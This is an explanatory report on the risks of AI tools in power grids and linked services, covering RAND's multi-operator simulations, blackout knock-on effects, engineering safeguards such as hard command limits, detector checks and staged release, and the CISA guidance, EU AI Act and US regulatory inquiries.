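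According to the paper, the system performed well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold". With one or three AI users of each type, the result rose steadily, and quickly with three, to an average of about −15,000 or −16,000, close to the best possible value of about zero. With six or more, a growing number of runs fell towards a much worse stable state of about −4.5 million, and runs that reached it did not recover.

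Tapia and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the mistakes. An operator limited to small changes can make only small mistakes, which the next operator can correct, but one with the full range can make a mistake too large for the others to offset. Under the formula, a wider range could also make mistakes more frequent. Suppose T times the shortfall from the best option is 5 for every other option. An operator with ten of these worse options chooses one of them about 6% of the time, and an operator with a hundred does so about 40% of the time.

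This depends heavily on how the model defines "AI". In this experiment, the simulated AI users had more options but were no more likely than anyone else to pick the best one. A real optimiser should choose better as well as search more widely. Tapia and colleagues did not see the same collapse when they separately gave AI users a higher T, faster decisions or more reliable communications.

The operators with AI also followed the rules of the original model, which Tapia and colleagues adapted from earlier research. Runs of that model without any AI label fell into the same bad state, although its inventors had not reported such a split. The results could therefore equally mean that limiting some operators to small steps stabilises this particular game. When all operators were limited to small steps, the runs settled at about −970,000, which was worse than the best results but avoided the collapse.

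RAND describes the work more boldly in an article for general readers, as thousands of simulations of "a working power grid". The article also says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The working paper describes no such confusion. In its simulations, operators without AI acted as a buffer but could not move far enough to compensate.

The model does not include overloaded lines or cascades, so a fall in its score represents lost efficiency rather than a blackout. Its results are a reason to test AI tools in groups as well as individually, and to limit how far each tool can change its plan in one step. A grid operator could not use them to determine how many companies could safely adopt AI.

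### From the power grid to water, gas, phones and hospitals

When the power fails, other services continue on stored water, batteries and fuel until these run out. Suppose the storage tank used in earlier examples, with a base of 10 square metres, holds three metres of water when its pump stops. If customers draw 5 litres a second, its 30,000 litres last 100 minutes. A larger tank or a backup pump would keep the water flowing longer, but places on high ground may lose pressure well before the tank is empty. When pressure in the pipes drops, contaminated water can seep in through leaks, so the utility may have to flush the pipes and test the water even after the pumps restart.

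Gas pipelines use compressors to keep up the pressure. Some of these run on gas and others on electricity, and even a gas-driven station needs power for its controls. A power cut can therefore reduce the supply of gas to the power stations that burn it. Suppose every 100 megawatts of demand that an operator cuts also stops gas equipment that supports 30 megawatts of generation. The operator then has to cut another 30, which removes a further 9, and so on. The total is

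100 / (1 − 0.3) = 143 megawatts

If the operator keeps power on the lines that feed compressors, the total stays at 100. A tool that recommends which customers to disconnect therefore needs an accurate list of these lines. If the list is out of date, a plan that looks correct in the power-flow program could cause a fuel shortage an hour later.

Telecoms equipment usually has batteries and sometimes generators. When this backup power runs out, customers lose phone service, and grid operators may lose telemetry and contact with field crews if those links depend on public networks. The state estimator then has fewer readings while the network is changing fastest. Operators can send crews to substations to read meters and switch breakers by hand, as FirstEnergy began to do in 2003, but the crews still need a way to report what they find.

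Hospitals normally have diesel generators for essential equipment. In a long outage, they depend on those generators starting, powering the cooling and water pumps, and being refuelled. Filling stations and fuel depots need electricity for their pumps, and blocked roads or failed traffic lights can delay deliveries. Even a hospital that still has power may have to move patients if the city's water pressure fails.

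These losses also slow the return of electricity. Most power stations need outside power to start, so after a total blackout operators begin with the few that can start alone. This is called a black start. They then energise lines in stages and reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the running generators to supply. Each step needs working communications, fuel and staff who can reach the site. ENTSO-E's recommendations after the Iberian blackout cover black-start capability and testing, communication and reconnection.

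Meyer-Tien reports that Portugal had power back after about 12 hours and Spain after almost 16. In the 2003 blackout, some parts of the United States waited four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The two events differed in size, damage and available generation, so other services alone cannot explain the difference in recovery time.

A blackout could also make learned detectors unreliable in many services at once. Pumps stop, compressors slow down and phone equipment switches to batteries, and the training data may include few or no examples of these conditions. A waterworks and a gas company might both face a run of false alarms from the same blackout, even if they bought entirely different models from separate suppliers.

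### Whether a learned model has caused an outage

Neither official investigation attributed its blackout to a learned model, but these two findings don't establish whether one has contributed to a public outage elsewhere. Most of the AI tools described earlier for advising grid control rooms are still in trials or leave the decision to an operator, so learned models have had few opportunities to cause an outage directly. An indirect contribution, such as a poor forecast that left too little generation in reserve, would be harder to trace.

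Investigators would need to know that the model was in use, what data it had received and what it had recommended. RAND suggests that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. Such reports might not be enough to establish the cause. The Task Force never determined why some of FirstEnergy's remote terminals failed in 2003 while others kept working, even though the software was conventional and investigators had access to the utility's staff.

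## Safeguards, fallback arrangements and rules

Some safeguards keep working when the AI is wrong and nobody has noticed. A float switch, for example, cuts power to a pump regardless of what the detector reports. Others help only if a person or a program notices the error in time. Trials before deployment can remove errors early, but only the kinds that the trials reveal. When money is short, safeguards that work without the error being noticed should come first, because an unnoticed error has the most time to grow.

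### Independent protection devices

A protection device that works separately from the AI guards against both faults the AI misses and wrong commands it gives. The device's independence can matter more than its reliability. Suppose a tank's AI detector misses 30% of dangerous faults, and its float switch fails 1% of the time it is needed. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both fail in 0.3% of faults. But if one fault in twenty disables a power supply that both depend on, both fail in about 5.3% of faults. A float switch that failed a tenth as often would lower that only to about 5.0%.

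Among the experiments on detectors, the best evidence for such devices comes from Kravchik and colleagues' simulated chemical plant. Their manipulated data defeated the detector in all four scenarios, but the safety system still shut the plant down. Shutdowns are also the main drawback of this safeguard. They can be serious on a grid, where relays and generator protection kept equipment safe but spread the blackouts of 2003 and 2025.

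*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, warns that AI can create ways to bypass existing safety processes, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

### Hard limits on commands

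A controller can also refuse extreme commands, whether they come from software or from an operator who followed bad advice. If the AI proposes a value, the controller uses the nearest value uₜ that satisfies

L ≤ uₜ ≤ H and |uₜ − uₜ₋₁| ≤ r

where L and H are the lowest and highest values allowed and r is the largest change allowed in one step. These limits belong in the controller, because a fault in the AI software could disable limits that ran on the same computer.

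Suppose a redispatch tool may shift at most 20 megawatts every five minutes. A mistaken instruction to shift 200 megawatts would take 50 minutes to carry out, which gives operators time to stop it. But a correct instruction of the same size would take just as long, which could be too slow in an emergency. The limit would also allow the recommendation in the earlier three-line example, which added only 15 megawatts to a route that had already lost a line.

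RAND's simulations show a similar trade-off. When all the simulated operators could make only small changes, the system avoided its worst state but settled at a worse result than in its best runs. The formaldehyde software put such a limit on the changes it advised instead of on commands.

### Manual operation and drills

Staff need another way to run the plant if the AI fails or they stop trusting it. CISA asks owners to set performance and safety thresholds at which a process returns to a non-AI system, and to make sure the process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. This fallback only works if someone maintains the older system in the meantime. For example, a utility that cancels its old forecasting program to save the licence fee can't return to that program when the AI fails.

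Drills guard against the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. CISA identifies the same risk and recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. The main drawback of drills is the working time they take. If five crews of three people each spend four hours a quarter in a simulator with the AI switched off, the drills take 240 working hours a year.

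The evidence for drills is indirect. Investigators of the 2003 blackout criticised FirstEnergy for not using a simulator to train its operators for emergencies, but the company had many other failings. The experiments with AI advice were too short to measure lost skills or how much practice would restore them.

### Checking the inputs and the detector

Input checks help guard against failed sensors and broken data links. Before a reading reaches the model, software can reject it if it is too old, outside the sensor's range or inconsistent with other readings, such as a tank level that stays flat while the pump is running. In the earlier simulation of a neural state estimator, errors stayed low when a conventional test corrected bad data first. But such checks cannot catch false readings that agree with each other. They may also reject accurate readings. For example, a burst main can make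 the pressure fall faster than a check on sudden changes allows.

A heartbeat is a regular test signal that shows whether a program is still running. FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14. If it had been required to produce a test alarm every minute, with a warning on a separate screen after three missed ones, the operators could have known it had failed by about 14:18, roughly 45 minutes before the first of the three tree contacts.

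A detector can keep running and still miss every fault, so it needs a test beyond checking that it is running. Once a shift, software could add a known fault to a copy of the live data and check whether the detector flags it. This would reveal, for instance, that a drop in normal scores had left the threshold too high. The copy must stay separate from the live controls, and passing the test shows only that the detector can find that kind of fault.

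### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A model can perform badly in conditions missing from its training data, even if every reading is correct. The simplest protection is to compare each input with its range in that data. If the coldest training day was −5 °C, the model's forecast for a −12 °C day should carry a warning.

This check becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows. If each of 50 independent inputs is outside its old range 1% of the time, at least one is outside its range about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The check would also miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. The squared distance can catch some of those, but it also raises false alarms.

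Another approach estimates how wrong the model might be. AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, uses a method called conformal prediction for this, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary of the project's work up to September 2025. In its basic form, engineers collect the sizes of n past errors, sort them and take number

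k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up, where α is the share of cases the range may miss. With 99 past errors and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 300 megawatts, the software reports each forecast as plus or minus 300 megawatts, and the range should contain the true value at least 90% of the time.

That guarantee holds only if the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones. In the earlier cold-weather example, a forecast that continued the old trend was 2,100 megawatts too low at −12 °C, seven times the stated margin. This kind of uncertainty estimate is therefore least reliable in unprecedented weather, which is also when operators would most need it.

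AI4REALNET is also developing a program to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. *AINETUS*, Bessa's February 2026 presentation of the project's open-source assistant, lists the program among the highlights but gives no success rate.

### When the software declines to answer

Software that detects an unfamiliar condition can abstain, meaning it gives no recommendation. This protects operators from advice that is probably wrong, but can leave them without help in an emergency.

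The earlier formula for when AI advice does more harm than good also shows when the AI should abstain. In that example, operators working alone succeeded 86% of the time, and they were better off without advice once more than about 12% of it was wrong. If years of relying on the tool reduced their own success rate to 76%, that limit would rise to 37%, and they would be better off with the tool even when a third of its advice was wrong. A utility that wants its software to abstain safely therefore also has to keep its operators in practice.

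Average availability can hide how often a tool is unavailable under stress. Suppose a tool is unavailable for 88 hours in a year, or about 1% of the time, and 30 of those hours fall within the year's 50 hours of severe storms. It is available 99% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time during severe storms.

The software could abstain partially by withholding its ranking of options while still showing the calculated line flows. Similarly, the formaldehyde software showed only a range when its two parts disagreed. A detector should display a prominent notice when it abstains, because an operator could otherwise take the absence of an alarm for an all-clear. None of the experiments on the formaldehyde software tested whether operators cope better with a tool that abstains than with an unreliable one.

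### Comparing unlike detectors

A second detector can catch faults that the first misses. Suppose two detectors each detect 90% of faults, have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and make one decision every 30 seconds. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Alarm rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 0.1% | 3 a day |
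| Either detector flags | 99% | 0.2% | 6 a day |
| Both detectors flag | 81% | 0.0001% | 1 a year |

Real detectors rarely make fully independent errors. If both detectors miss exactly the same faults, the "either" rule still detects only 90% of faults and can double the false alarms. The paired detectors should therefore work in different ways. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, only one pair combined a detector that checks sequences of readings with one that checks each moment separately, and manipulated readings were far less likely to fool both detectors in that pair. Blakely's results also support combining different methods, since PCA reconstruction found the pinned sensors that the change-point detector missed. But every detector in Blakely's tests missed replayed readings, so the readings still need to be checked against something outside the data, such as a field crew's report.

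### Running silently beside operators

In silent running, the software receives live data but operators do not see its output. Engineers later compare its flags and recommendations with what happened. The comparison can reveal a threshold that produces too many false alarms, or a mismatch between archived training data and live readings. On the HAI testbed, for example, one threshold flagged more than four times as many normal samples as intended. A silent trial would have revealed this before anyone had to respond to the alarms.

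Rare conditions are much harder to cover. If a tool makes n recommendations without a dangerous one, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool makes one recommendation each evening for a year and all of them are safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of unsafe recommendations is 0.8%. If only five of those evenings were stormy, the limit for storms is 45%, so the trial would provide almost no evidence that the tool is safe in a storm.

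Silent running also cannot show how operators would react to the advice, or what would have happened if they had followed it. Someone must also review the results. PJM's volunteers could not watch their dashboards continuously, so a utility that relies on staff to do the reviewing in their spare time may learn little from a year of silent running.

### Testing on rare events, and AI4REALNET's protocol

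Simulators can produce storms and failures on demand. AI4REALNET's test plan, one of the more detailed, has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across three sectors. It uses Grid2Op for electricity, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. CORDIS describes "perturbation agents", programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures while the AI is working. These could test how AI handles missing or wrong data, which the earlier grid contests did not do because they always gave the AI agents complete and correct data.

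The plan also measures how well a system recovers after a disturbance. Suppose one agent's performance drops by 40% and recovers steadily over 10 minutes, while another's drops by 20% and recovers steadily over an hour. The total loss is half the drop multiplied by the recovery time, which is 200 percent-minutes for the first agent and 600 for the second. A test that recorded only the size of the drop would rank the second agent higher, despite its larger total loss.

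Other indicators cover operators' workload, trust and experience with the software. The project studies three arrangements: full human control, humans and AI learning from each other, and full AI control.

CORDIS reports that an agent trained to imitate good decisions outperformed reinforcement-learning agents, but it gives no figures and no scores on the 62 indicators. The protocol therefore describes in detail what to measure, but the CORDIS summary does not show that any system passes. The project ends in March 2027. Bessa gives its budget as about €4 million and describes a plan to combine the parts at the French operator RTE in April 2026.

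Even a good score would be limited evidence, because it would come from a simulator. Most of Blakely's detectors did far worse on a real plant, and a simulated attack covers only the failures its designers thought of.

### Staged release

A staged release limits the damage from problems that testing missed. CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, preferably with real control hardware attached, and finally in the live plant. TenneT also introduced GridOptions cautiously, covering nine substations and using a fixed shortlist of plans. The main drawback of a staged release is delay, and different crews may work with different tools for a while.

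But a small trial can't reveal harm that appears only when many companies use similar software. In RAND's simulations, the collapses appeared only after many operators had adopted AI. A utility could release such a tool in careful stages and find nothing wrong while its neighbours did the same.

EPRI launched the SAFERai.power initiative in 2026 to give companies a common way to judge whether a tool is ready. T&D World reports three planned products. A risk framework will describe failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails. Templates will let suppliers and utilities document each system's risks, and an open-source toolkit will support assessments that are stricter for riskier uses. The founding members include NERC, PJM, MISO, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

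The launch announcement contains no test results. Some members sell AI and others buy it, so they could use the initiative to agree on what evidence a supplier must provide before a purchase. The templates would be more useful if they required results from storms and degraded data as well as a description of the risks.

### The December 2025 principles

The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, including the Cyber Security Centre of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The guidance has four principles: owners should understand AI, consider whether they need it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

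CISA asks owners to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and to log inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. It says people should take part in critical decisions, and owners should "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Owners should also know how a detector's false alarms compare with the number of real events, which few published test scores show.

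Besides having a manual mode, owners should add AI failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. Contracts should let the operator disable AI features and require suppliers to report any sign that a product can give improper advice. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access into it, which makes it harder for an attacker who takes over the AI to reach the plant.

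To deal with drift, the guidance recommends setting safe operating bounds, validating the model regularly and updating it with new plant data. It doesn't explain how to keep those updates from making the model treat a slow fault as normal.

CISA says that software safety thresholds can move from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. This suggestion could weaken a plant's protection if an owner took it as a reason to remove fixed limits. A learned detector could miss a dangerous reading that fits the usual pattern, and without fixed limits nothing else would flag it.

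The guidance also leaves the owner to set most numbers. Its example, a hypothetical maintenance system for a generator, has targets of predicting failures 30 days ahead and cutting downtime by 25%, but requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare", so two companies could both claim to follow the principles even if one had a false-alarm rate a hundred times the other's.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, which can bring duties such as documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

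McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, sets out three conditions for high-risk status. The developer must intend the system as a safety component, meaning that it directly protects people or equipment from physical harm. The system must help run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or electricity, heating, gas or water supplies. The organisation using it must also have the legal status of a "critical entity", so the same detector could be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another.

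The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how hard it is to draw the line.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data so that an operator can check them |
| Acting as a pressure sensor in a water system | Warning a grid control room of a likely outage, as one of several precautions |
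| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasting grid imbalances under human supervision |

The two examples in the first row could describe the same software, because an operator usually checks an anomaly to decide whether to act. The Commission correctly argues that a false warning of an outage does not itself cause one, but it ignores missed warnings. In 2003, the missing alarms did more harm than any false one. The Commission also accepts that a bad imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but does not consider the forecasting system high-risk because the link to harm is indirect.

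These examples have no legal force. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The public consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026.

McCann FitzGerald notes that the Act does not apply to high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility could therefore run an old detector indefinitely without meeting the new duties. The exemption might discourage improvements if owners feared that a redesign would bring the system under the Act.

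### US reliability standards and state inquiries

In the United States, NERC's mandatory standards apply to companies on the main power grid regardless of what software they use. A legal overview for power generators (Mondaq, 2026) lists three security standards that apply when AI interacts with operational technology. CIP-005 covers the electronic boundary around important systems, CIP-007 covers their security management, and CIP-010 covers changes to their configuration.

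Frequent model updates could be hard to fit into rules on controlled changes. A detector that recalculates its baseline every hour changes 8,760 times a year, and a company would need to know which of those updates count as configuration changes. It is also unsettled whether a company would face the same enforcement for a reliability violation caused by an AI decision as for one caused by a human decision. NERC's standards do not cover waterworks.

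State regulators have begun by asking utilities what AI they use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their policies and procedures. According to Utility Dive, the order lists risks such as hallucinations, configuration errors and "functional brittleness". WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and that the commission will use the answers to decide whether it needs new rules.

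The New York order only opens an inquiry, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. The first inventories are due around 16 November 2026, so the commission's warnings describe possible risks, not findings about particular utilities. The commission defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That could include optimisation tools such as GridOptions, which contains no trained model. The reports must cover uses and policies. Unless the commission also asks for error rates and failures, it will learn where utilities use AI but not how well it works.

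In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's regulator to review utilities' use of AI, including how much human oversight each system has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Arizona had already opened a similar inquiry.

### Whether a person should approve every action

Keeping AI advisory lets operators add facts the software lacks, such as a phoned report that a line has tripped. It also keeps them in practice at making decisions, and Bessa stresses that humans remain accountable. Fuxjäger and colleagues found that most of their planned grid actions still helped when the wind forecast was wrong, but a small share caused severe overloads. An operator with time to check might stop some of the harmful actions.

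Operator approval protects the grid only if the operator checks the proposals. An operator who accepts every proposal within seconds adds delay and takes the blame for errors, but prevents few of them.

Some events also leave no time for human approval. During the Iberian blackout, 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and the separation from France. In the formaldehyde experiments, participants with AI advice took between 63 and 117 seconds on average to make their first change. Most of them were students, and the plant was of a different kind, but even an expert would struggle to read, check and carry out a recommendation in 24 seconds.

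Bessa argues that conventional tools can be too slow for real-time decisions such as topology changes. This is a reason to speed up the calculations, but not necessarily to let the software act alone. If a calculation takes ten seconds instead of ten minutes, the operator could use the time saved to check the result.

Relays and automatic load shedding already act without approval, and engineers can test their fixed rules in advance, so the need for fast action does not by itself justify using a learned model. Swissgrid's AI tool activates control energy without approval for each action, but this task is routine and fairly narrow. The example is weak support for automating decisions in a blackout, for which there are few examples to train on.

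Operators could instead approve an action before it is needed. A learned model might calculate in the morning which customers to disconnect if two particular lines fail. An operator would check the plan and arm it for a few hours, and a simple device would carry it out if both lines tripped. This gives the operator time to think and still lets the device act in a fraction of a second.

This arrangement fails if the plan does not fit the event. Load shedding could have stopped the cascade in 2003, but in Spain it could have raised the voltage further. An armed plan would therefore need to check present voltages as well as the failed lines, and to expire after a set time in case the network changes. When operators have minutes to act, their approval is worth the delay. For events that last seconds, a simple device with limits that a person has approved beforehand is safer on present evidence,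 even if a learned model helped to prepare those limits.
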